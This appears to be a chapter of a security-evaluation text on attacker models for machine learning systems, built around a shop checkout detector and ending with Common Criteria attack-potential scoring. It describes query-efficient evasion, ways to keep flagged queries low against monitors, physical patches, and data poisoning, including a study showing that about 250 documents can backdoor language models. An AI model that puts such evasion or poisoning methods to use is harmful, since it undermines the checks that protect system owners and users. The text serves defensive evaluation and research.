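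The attack succeeded on all 100 test pictures for both ImageNet classifiers, with about 490 queries each. Chistyakova and Pautov also proved that the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds if the surrogate reproduces the target's answers with some confidence and the attacker can always fool the surrogate. The changes to the pictures averaged 12–17% of the brightness range, so these query counts are not comparable with those for the 5% limit.

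The surrogate needed so few pictures because it only had to imitate the target on inputs close to one picture. A rival who wanted to sell a working copy of the detector would need answers for the shop's entire range. The number of queries needed to extract a model therefore depends on how good the copy must be, and a developer who claims resistance to extraction has to say how good a copy would count as a failure.

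Extraction can also look like normal use. A regular customer who buys 30 items a week collects 300 labelled examples in ten weeks of shopping. Only the later queries, which test patches, would look odd.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Attack researchers usually count all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, objected that some queries cost the attacker far more than others. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter can upload holiday photographs all day, but each picture that the filter catches may bring the account closer to suspension. They call the caught ones flagged queries and give the attacker's cost as

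cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. In the existing label-only attacks they tested, half or more of the queries were flagged.

An attacker looking for the decision boundary can limit flagged queries by using strategies from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. For 1,000 floors, halving the range each time takes about ten drops but breaks about five eggs. Climbing one floor at a time breaks only one egg but takes up to 1,000 drops. With two eggs, the climber can go up about 32 floors at a time until the first breaks, then go one floor at a time from the last safe floor, for at most about 63 drops. In the attack, each query corresponds to a drop and each flagged query to a broken egg.

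Debenedetti and colleagues compared an ordinary attack with a stealthy one, designed to have fewer queries flagged, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The ordinary attack used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The stealthy one used 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. On a platform with similar rules, the stealthy attacker would need 12 accounts and the ordinary one 25, even though the stealthy attack makes more queries in total.

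Two papers dispute this result. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries add up too, because some stealthy attacks make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. Both objections favour the defender, but they assume that the defender counts the queries.

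Failed attempts are less risky for an attacker at the checkout than on a social network. If the machine correctly identifies a patched bottle as wine, the thief's attempt has failed, but the correct result doesn't trigger an alarm. The thief can cancel the item and try again. To make failed attempts riskier, the shop would have to monitor something else, such as repeated cancellations.

A monitor can also look for runs of similar pictures. The one in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) detected attacks within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That would interrupt most attacks that need hundreds of queries, but it may be too late for one that needs 20. Attackers can also adapt to a monitor, and Liu and colleagues got past an earlier one.

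### From queries to hours

A query budget means little to a shop manager until it is converted into time. An attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 56 hours at the till, at 20 seconds per item. Through an online interface that allows 1,000 queries a day, it takes ten days. On a purchased copy of the device that processes 50 pictures a second, it takes just over three minutes.

| Queries | At the till (20 seconds each) | Online interface (1,000 a day) | Own device (50 a second) |
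|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 minutes | Same day | Under a second |
| 500 | 2.8 hours | Same day | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 1 day | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 10 days | 3.3 minutes |
| 100,000 | 23 days without a break | 100 days | 33 minutes |

The till column underestimates the time an attacker would need. Nobody can scan for 56 hours in a row, and at 30 items per visit, 10,000 queries would take 334 visits. If each query requires a newly printed patch, 20 seconds is also too short. The online column may overestimate the time, because the limit of 1,000 queries a day applies to each account, so an attacker with ten accounts could make 10,000 a day.

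The last column matters most for a product that anyone can buy. Suya and colleagues point out that a model can run on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, a protected area that hides the model's weights. The attacker can still query the model without limit. This attacker can perfect a patch at home and visit the shop once, so the shop's rate limits and attendants have no effect.

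The conversion also shows how quickly a rate limit can become ineffective as attacks need fewer queries. At the till, the 100,000 queries needed in 2017 would have taken more than three weeks of continuous scanning, which made the attack impractical, whereas an attack that needs 20 queries takes seven minutes. Common Criteria scores the time an attack takes separately from the attacker's opportunity to carry it out, so evaluators need to know both the number of queries and the conditions under which the attacker makes them.

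### What to write in the scope statement

For the checkout, a scope statement might cover "attackers who make at most 500 queries in total, over all visits and accomplices, who see only the product name and price, and who can choose each query after seeing the previous answer". It should also specify how fast the attacker can make queries, what the shop does about repeated cancellations, how many final attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker may own a copy of the machine. If the attacker may own one, the limit of 500 holds only if the machine itself enforces it.

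Most of these limits lie outside the machine learning component. The online service enforces the daily quota, and the shop decides whether an attendant responds to cancelled scans. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer could list these limits among the untested assumptions. A shop that removes the attendant would then no longer meet the conditions of the claim, even though the detector is the same.

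The tester should try the best attacks available, record which ones they tried, and use the whole query budget. A developer who tested the ImageNet classifier with RayS in 2020 could have reported that an attack limited to 50 queries succeeds about one time in six, but the 2026 attack succeeds more than half the time with the same limit.

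## What the attacker can change and wants to achieve

A thief who knows the detector's weights must still be able to change something, such as the bottle, the training pictures or the software. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers and detectors.

| Capability | Example at the checkout | Attacks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Control of test inputs | Sticks a patch on a bottle | Evasion, and setting off a backdoor |
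| Control of training data | Adds or alters pictures that the detector learns from | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Control of labels | Marks pictures of wine as "milk" | Ordinary poisoning (clean-label poisoning works without it) |
| Control of the model | Edits the weights or supplies a doctored model | Model poisoning |
| Control of source code | Tampers with the training program or a library it uses | Backdoors, especially if an outside firm does the training |
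| Query access | Scans goods and reads the screen | Black-box evasion, extraction, and attacks that waste the system's time or energy |

An attacker who cannot choose the labels can use clean-label poisoning. For example, a wine supplier could alter the product photographs it sends to the shop so that the detector learns something false from them, even if the shop's staff label them correctly.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular signal, or trigger, sets off. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data. In the earlier sticky-note example, the attacker has to get the notes into the training pictures and later stick one on a real stop sign.

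### Capability without knowledge

Knowledge is roughly what an attacker can read, and capability is what an attacker can alter. For example, an attacker who can read a model's weights can use them to calculate an adversarial patch, but this is unnecessary if the attacker can overwrite the weights.

Suppose the checkout's developer pays a contractor to label training pictures. A dishonest worker at the contractor has never seen the detector's design or weights, but can put a red dot on a few hundred pictures of wine and label them "milk". After training, a red dot on a real bottle may be enough to fool the detector. Under the usual labels, this worker is a black-box attacker and the banned former employee mentioned earlier is a white-box attacker, because the former employee has a copy of the weights, but the worker is the greater danger to the shop.

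### The perturbation set

Research on evasion usually describes the attacker's capability as a perturbation set, the set of changes to an input that the attacker may make. The standard version allows the attacker to replace an input x with any x′ in

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Here ε is the limit and ‖·‖ₚ is a norm, a measure of how large the change is. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L₀, loosely called a norm, is the number of changed pixels. The attacker wins if the model gives a wrong answer for any picture in the set.

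A strip of four pixels from a striped wine label has brightness values of 200, 50, 200 and 50 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Under L∞ with ε = 8, each pixel can take 17 whole-number values, so the allowed set contains 17⁴ = 83,521 pictures. The table shows three changes an attacker might want to make.

| Change | New pixels | L∞ | L₂ | L₀ | Allowed under L∞, ε = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
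| Adjust every pixel slightly | 208, 42, 208, 42 | 8 | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| Cover one pixel with a white sticker | 200, 255, 200, 50 | 205 | 205 | 1 | No |
| Shift the view by one pixel | 50, 200, 50, 200 | 150 | 300 | 4 | No |

A limit of one changed pixel under L₀ would reverse the first two answers, so a value of ε is meaningful only if the claim also gives the norm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the point illustrated in the last row, that people barely notice a shift of one pixel, but for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. A detector could therefore classify all 83,521 pictures correctly and still fail when the bottle stands slightly to the left.

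A patch needs a different formula. In their checkout study, Liu and colleagues used

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

where δ is the patch, M is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker can change the pixels under the patch as much as they like but cannot change any others.

Even this formula describes a patch pasted into a digital file. With a printed patch, the attacker chooses δ but no longer controls x′ exactly. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise among the things a physical attack has to survive. To prepare for this, attackers optimise the patch over many randomly altered views. Liu and colleagues, for example, distorted their pictures and rotated them by up to 30 degrees in either direction.

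### More realistic rules

The standard formula also assumes that the attacker starts from a given input, x. A spammer doesn't start from one and can write any message that conveys the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues proposed five sets of rules for what an attacker may submit, and looked for a real situation that fitted each.

| What the attacker may submit | Real situation |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | None found |
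| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match, cropped to avoid copyright detection |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The standard formula comes closest to the first row, the only row without a real example. By 2018, more than fifty papers on defences had used it, often citing security as the motivation. A common justification was that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

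The thief at the checkout belongs in the fourth row, because the picture has to include the wine but doesn't have to look normal when nobody is watching. If the shop hires an attendant, the patch also has to look unsuspicious.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence against small changes still works when the attacker may make other kinds of changes. They chose the best defence at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its developers had designed it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. An even simpler attack, which drew a random line across the picture, typically needed six tries to cause an error.

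Some attackers don't have to change anything. They submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack. A thief could look for a wine that the detector already confuses with something cheap. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary goods make this attack easier.

### Printed patches in front of real cameras

Liu and colleagues tested printed patches on the image-recognition services of two Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and JD. They took 80 pictures, photographing four products from five angles and at four distances. Without patches, Taobao identified 100% of the pictures correctly and JD 95%. With patches, accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD. Any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, and in one example one of the platforms labelled milk as decorations. Liu and colleagues reported no physical test with a plain sticker,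 so some of the drop may have come from covering part of the product.

A patch that works on one object may fail on another. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a test with a patch printed for a bottle. YOLO v5, the detector family used in the mock shop, recognised the bare bottle with more than 90% confidence. With the patch, it reported a chair from the front and a television at a slight tilt. On two other bottles, it still reported "bottle" but put the box in the wrong place. Four conditions are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a thief who had tested a patch on one brand of wine would have reason to doubt that it would work on another.

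Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a larger test on four car models sold in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide traffic signs, and designed each on two surrogate models. They then drove each car towards stop signs, speed limit signs or both, depending on which it could recognise. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models.

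Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, so the average understates the risk for that car. Wang and colleagues also tested only at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether printing weakens an attack. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) describes decals meant to fool aerial cameras, tested physically on a diecast model vehicle indoors. The success rate was 12.1% in simulation, while the physical tests gave only an upper bound of 13.3%. These figures are compatible, but the sample was too small to reveal any gap. A claim about "physical attacks" should therefore include the number of trials, the objects and the conditions.

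### A share of the data or a number of documents

For poisoning attacks, a limit on how much training data the attacker controls replaces the perturbation set. Researchers have expressed this limit as a share p of the data or as a number n of documents. In a training set of N documents, n = p × N, so the two are equivalent as long as N is fixed. But an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to supply 1,000 documents if the training set has a million, and a million if it has a billion. Large models trained on more data are therefore much harder to poison if the attack requires a fixed share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of documents.

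*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested which assumption fits language models. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

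The aim was a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they considered an increase of more than 50 a success.

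The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

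They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. More complex backdoors might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The study doesn't indicate how many pictures would poison a checkout detector.

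Attackers also have to get their documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up there. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of those passed developers' data-cleaning filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The amount of work implied by "the attacker controls 250 documents" therefore depends heavily on whether it means documents posted or documents included in the training set.

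The poisoned share of the training data may still be the better measure for other goals. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates a model's general loss of quality to the fraction of its training text that is corrupted. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data, whereas a backdoor uses a trigger that clean data rarely contain. A claim about poisoning should therefore state the attacker's goal along with the limit on poisoned data.

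### Goals and what counts as success

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into three groups: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. At the checkout, these could mean jamming the machine, paying for wine as if it were milk, and copying the detector.

Attacks that cause wrong answers can be targeted or indiscriminate. A targeted evasion attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "milk", while an indiscriminate one succeeds with any wrong answer. But "targeted poisoning" in the NIST terminology means causing errors on a few chosen inputs. Poisoning a model to misidentify one brand of wine is targeted in this sense, even if the attacker would accept any wrong answer. Anyone making a claim that covers "targeted attacks" should state whether the attacker chooses the input, the output or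 both.

An attacker may also want a detector to report products that are not there. This would not help a thief, but it might help someone who wanted to disrupt the shop or corrupt its stock records. Na and colleagues tested patches for this purpose, as well as patches that hide or alter products.

The rule for counting successes can matter as much as the goal. *CAAP* (2026), a study of printed patches against palmprint recognition, counted a targeted attack as successful if at least one of 20 photographs matched the chosen person. If each photograph had an independent 5% chance of matching, the attack would succeed 64% of the time under this rule. On a reader that locks after three attempts, it would succeed 14% of the time.

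Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with traffic signs. Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works, but three of the four cars tested kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. A patch that hides a stop sign from such a car in half the frames will probably fail, because the car is likely to detect the sign in another frame, whereas a poster that makes the car detect a false sign in half the frames will succeed. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50–90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Memory cannot explain all the failures in their road test, because the fourth car, which had no such memory, also resisted every attack.

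### Do real attackers behave like researchers?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics that research has neglected. One of their case studies is the study of phishing pages described earlier, in which attackers cropped and blurred images. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

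Another case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and combines machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Spammers also get no immediate response from the system. An experiment that attacks only a model from the last layer leaves out most of what a spammer has to overcome.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries but was the last to submit its solution. The team in third place used nearly twice as many queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attacker models should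 include the cost of people's time, and that defences can be worthwhile even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge.

Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast reached a similar verdict in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review commissioned by the British government. They analysed 323 academic papers from 2013 to 2023. About 60% presented white-box attacks, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. The reviewers called these assumptions unrealistic and found no defence that researchers had evaluated "in the wild". Their figures describe what researchers assumed, not how often real attackers obtain weights or poison data. The results on web comments suggest that interfering with training may be easier than the reviewers thought, at least for language models.

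The lack of recorded gradient attacks is also weak evidence that none occur. A victim who finds a strange sticker on a bottle, for example, may not be able to tell how the thief designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, and they call for better forensic methods.

An attacker can also benefit from the research without using gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. That strategy needs some feedback from the system, so the objection that attacks are impractical is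 strongest for systems that give none.

The main argument for worst-case testing is that a product must withstand future attackers as well as documented ones. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against worst-case attackers.

A test can assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model but very limited capability. In a white-box test under L∞ with ε = 8, the attacker knows every weight but can change each pixel value by at most 8, which rules out stickers. A model that passes this test may still fail when a shopper who knows nothing about it covers half the label. For the checkout, a useful worst case would combine full knowledge of the model with every physical change a shopper can make to a bottle.

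Gilmer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to weigh a defence's benefits against the resulting loss of accuracy. Their paper generally treats a higher error rate on ordinary inputs as a loss of security. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, replied that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He recommended choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison, a defended model made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A shop where one customer in a thousand cheats would therefore do better without that defence, unless a theft costs it far more than an ordinary error.

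## How Common Criteria calculates attack potential

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted attacker models to include the time people spend on an attack. Common Criteria evaluators already estimate this time, along with the skill, information, access and equipment the attack needs. They assign points to each of these five factors and add the points to get the attack potential.

The method is in an annex to ISO/IEC 18045, and the same text is available free as the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The points below come from the final draft of the 2022 edition. ISO/IEC published a new edition in May 2026. Its foreword lists revised terminology and evaluation tasks but no change to the points, though the list is too general to rule one out. The annex was informative in the 2022 draft and is now normative, meaning that it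 is part of the standard's requirements.

### The five factors

| Factor | Steps and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
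| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

Expertise means general skill, not knowledge of the particular product. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and knows how to devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only if the attack needs experts in quite different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation, so a team of ten cryptographers would score 6, the same as a single expert.

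The score for knowledge of the TOE depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. Published model weights are public, so an attacker who downloads them scores nothing for knowing them, despite being a white-box attacker.

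The window of opportunity combines how long the attacker needs access to the product with how many copies they need. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult beyond either of those limits. If an attack takes two weeks at a machine that guards check every night, there is no window, and the evaluator treats the attack as impossible in that setting.

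Standard equipment includes ordinary computers and software from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, or hundreds of computers linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is specially made, restricted or very expensive.

Attackers can often substitute one factor for another, for example by spending more time to make up for missing information. Evaluators use the combination with the lower total score. They may also choose a value between two steps, so an attack that needs twenty copies could score 2 or 3 for its window of opportunity. ISO/IEC acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

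The sum does not include the attacker's motivation, which ISO/IEC expects developers to consider when deciding how strong an attacker the product must resist. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro point out in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that the sum also leaves out the damage an attack would do. An attack that opens one locker can therefore have the same attack potential as one that opens a bank vault.

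### From points to a band

The total falls into one of five bands, named after the attacker who could carry out the attack. If the attack succeeds, the band limits which level the product can meet in AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria family of vulnerability-analysis requirements. AVA_VAN levels run from 1 to 5.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
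| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

ISO/IEC works through an attack on a computer system whose users log in with a four- to six-digit number. No digit may appear twice, and runs such as 7654 are not allowed. In the worst case, the user chooses four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but its counter resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. At 60 guesses an hour, finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

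Nobody controls access to the terminals, and the attacker needs no skill, inside information or special equipment. ISO/IEC gives the attack 1 point for elapsed time and none for anything else. It describes this total as below Basic, although its own table places 0–9 in Basic. It also assumes "easy access", which would score another point under the table's definition. Neither discrepancy affects the verdict, because a product fails at every level if an attack with fewer than 10 points succeeds.

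A harder attack involves more of the factors in the table. Suppose an office's electronic door locks store a secret key in a chip. An expert buys five identical locks and obtains an installer's manual that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. After three weeks of measuring the chip's power consumption, the expert knows how to extract the key and then needs half an hour at the office door.

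| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Restricted manual | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Five locks and half an hour at the door | 1 |
| Equipment | Power-measurement tools | 4 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

A total of 18 is in the Moderate band, so the lock can meet AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4. The evaluator also has to consider versions of the attack that might score lower. If the expert could manage without the manual by studying the locks for a few more days, the work would still take less than a month and the total would fall to 15. If standard equipment were also enough, the total would be 11 and the lock would fail AVA_VAN.3 as well, so a judgement about a single factor, such as equipment, can change the verdict.

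### AVA_VAN levels and the European scheme

The developer chooses the AVA_VAN level in the security target. According to ISO/IEC, the developer should rate every attack that must not succeed and choose a level that covers the highest rating. To rule out the 18-point attack, the lock's maker has to choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, groups the five levels into two. "Substantial" covers the lowest two levels and "high" covers the other three, according to Malacario and colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency.

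| Level | Must resist attackers up to | Fails if an attack succeeds with | Evaluator's analysis | EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 9 points or fewer | Search of public sources | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 9 points or fewer | Adds an unstructured analysis of the product | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 13 points or fewer | Focuses on areas of concern | High |
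| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 19 points or fewer | Follows a planned method | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 24 points or fewer | Follows a planned method | High |

The word "high" can therefore mislead a buyer. A product with a "high" EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.3 only has to withstand attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential, two bands below High. The office lock could earn such a certificate even if the evaluator knew about the 18-point attack.

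A higher AVA_VAN level doesn't always mean a stronger attacker. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 have the same threshold, but the evaluator looks for attacks more thoroughly at AVA_VAN.2.

### What a pass means

A pass means that the evaluator found no exploitable attack rated at or below the required level. Buyers would probably like it to mean something stronger. Let P(a) be the attack potential of an attack *a*, and let T be the lowest total that the product is allowed to succumb to: 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. The stronger claim is:

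for every attack *a*, if P(a) < T, then *a* fails.

The claim is that even the easiest successful attack scores at least T. The scope statement sets a limit on effort instead of listing attackers and attacks, so the claim also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, if they would score below T.

The evaluation supports a weaker claim:

for every attack *a* that the evaluator found, if P(a) < T, then *a* fails.

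The two claims differ by the attacks that the evaluator missed, so the value of a pass depends on how well the evaluator searched. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, ISO/IEC expects evaluators to know about flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists, but not in conference papers or university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search should include those papers and theses too. Researchers have published many of the known attacks on machine learning components as conference papers, so an evaluator at AVA_VAN.2 could miss an easy one and still have followed the method.

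Searches also become outdated, so the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if at least 30 days have passed before the final version of their report. Evaluators need not test attacks that appear to require more than the specified attack potential. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts the body, requires them to report only those residual vulnerabilities that fall in the band just above that potential. At AVA_VAN.2, for example, they would report an 11-point attack but not an 18-point one, so an empty list of residual vulnerabilities doesn't mean that attacks requiring more potential would fail.

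Even for attacks the evaluator found, P(a) is partly an estimate, because evaluators often demonstrate only the essential part of an attack and estimate what the rest would take. ISO/IEC also warns that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate ratings suggest. When rating attacks, evaluators also assume the environment described in the security target, which may include regular patrols.

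### Why smart cards have their own table

Suppose the expert publishes instructions for attacking the office lock. A proficient person with the right tools could then carry out the attack in less than a day. Elapsed time would fall to 0 points, expertise to 3 and knowledge to 0, for a total of 8 instead of 18. The same lock would no longer pass at any level.

Banks that issue smart cards need to know how hard an attack is to discover and how easily other criminals can repeat it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) therefore rates two phases of an attack separately, identification and exploitation. Identification means developing the attack and demonstrating it once. Exploitation means repeating it on another card. The evaluator assumes that a different attacker does this by following a script from the identification phase. The final rating is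 the sum of the two ratings.

Common Criteria made this distinction for all products until version 3.1, according to *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, guidance from SOG-IS, a group of European certification authorities. The smart-card industry kept it. The values below are from a 2025 draft by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The draft revises a document that the European Commission adopted in 2024.

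| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under 1 hour: 0; under 1 day: 1; under 1 week: 2; under 1 month: 3; over 1 month: 5; over 4 months, in justified cases: 6 | Under 1 hour: 0; under 1 day: 3; under 1 week: 4; under 1 month: 6; over 1 month: 8; over 4 months, in justified cases: 10 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 2; expert: 5; multiple experts: 7 | Layman: 0; proficient: 2; expert: 4; multiple experts: 6 |
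| Knowledge of the TOE | Public: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 4; critical: 6; critical+: 9 | Public: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 3; critical: 5; critical+: not practical |
| Access to the TOE | Under 10 samples: 0; under 30: 1; under 100: 2; over 100: 3 | Under 10 samples: 0; under 30: 2; under 100: 4; over 100: 6 |
| Equipment | None: 0; standard: 1; specialised: 3; bespoke: 5; multiple bespoke: 7 | None: 0; standard: 2; specialised: 4; bespoke: 6; multiple bespoke: 8 |
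| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Public or not required: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 | Does not apply |

The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity, because an attacker can take a card home and may destroy many cards before succeeding. The last factor covers special test cards, such as ones that lack some of the usual protections. Evaluators may use these cards to save time, but they have to account for how hard it would be for an attacker to get them. ENISA also rates equipment by price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is normally standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke.

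For comparison, the smart-card table would give the attack on the office lock 13 points for identification: 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for the manual and 3 for equipment. Exploitation by a proficient person with specialised equipment would add 2 + 4 = 6, for a total of 19. The total is one point higher than in the general table, but the verdict is worse because the smart-card table has higher thresholds.

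| Highest level the product can meet | General table | Smart cards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more |

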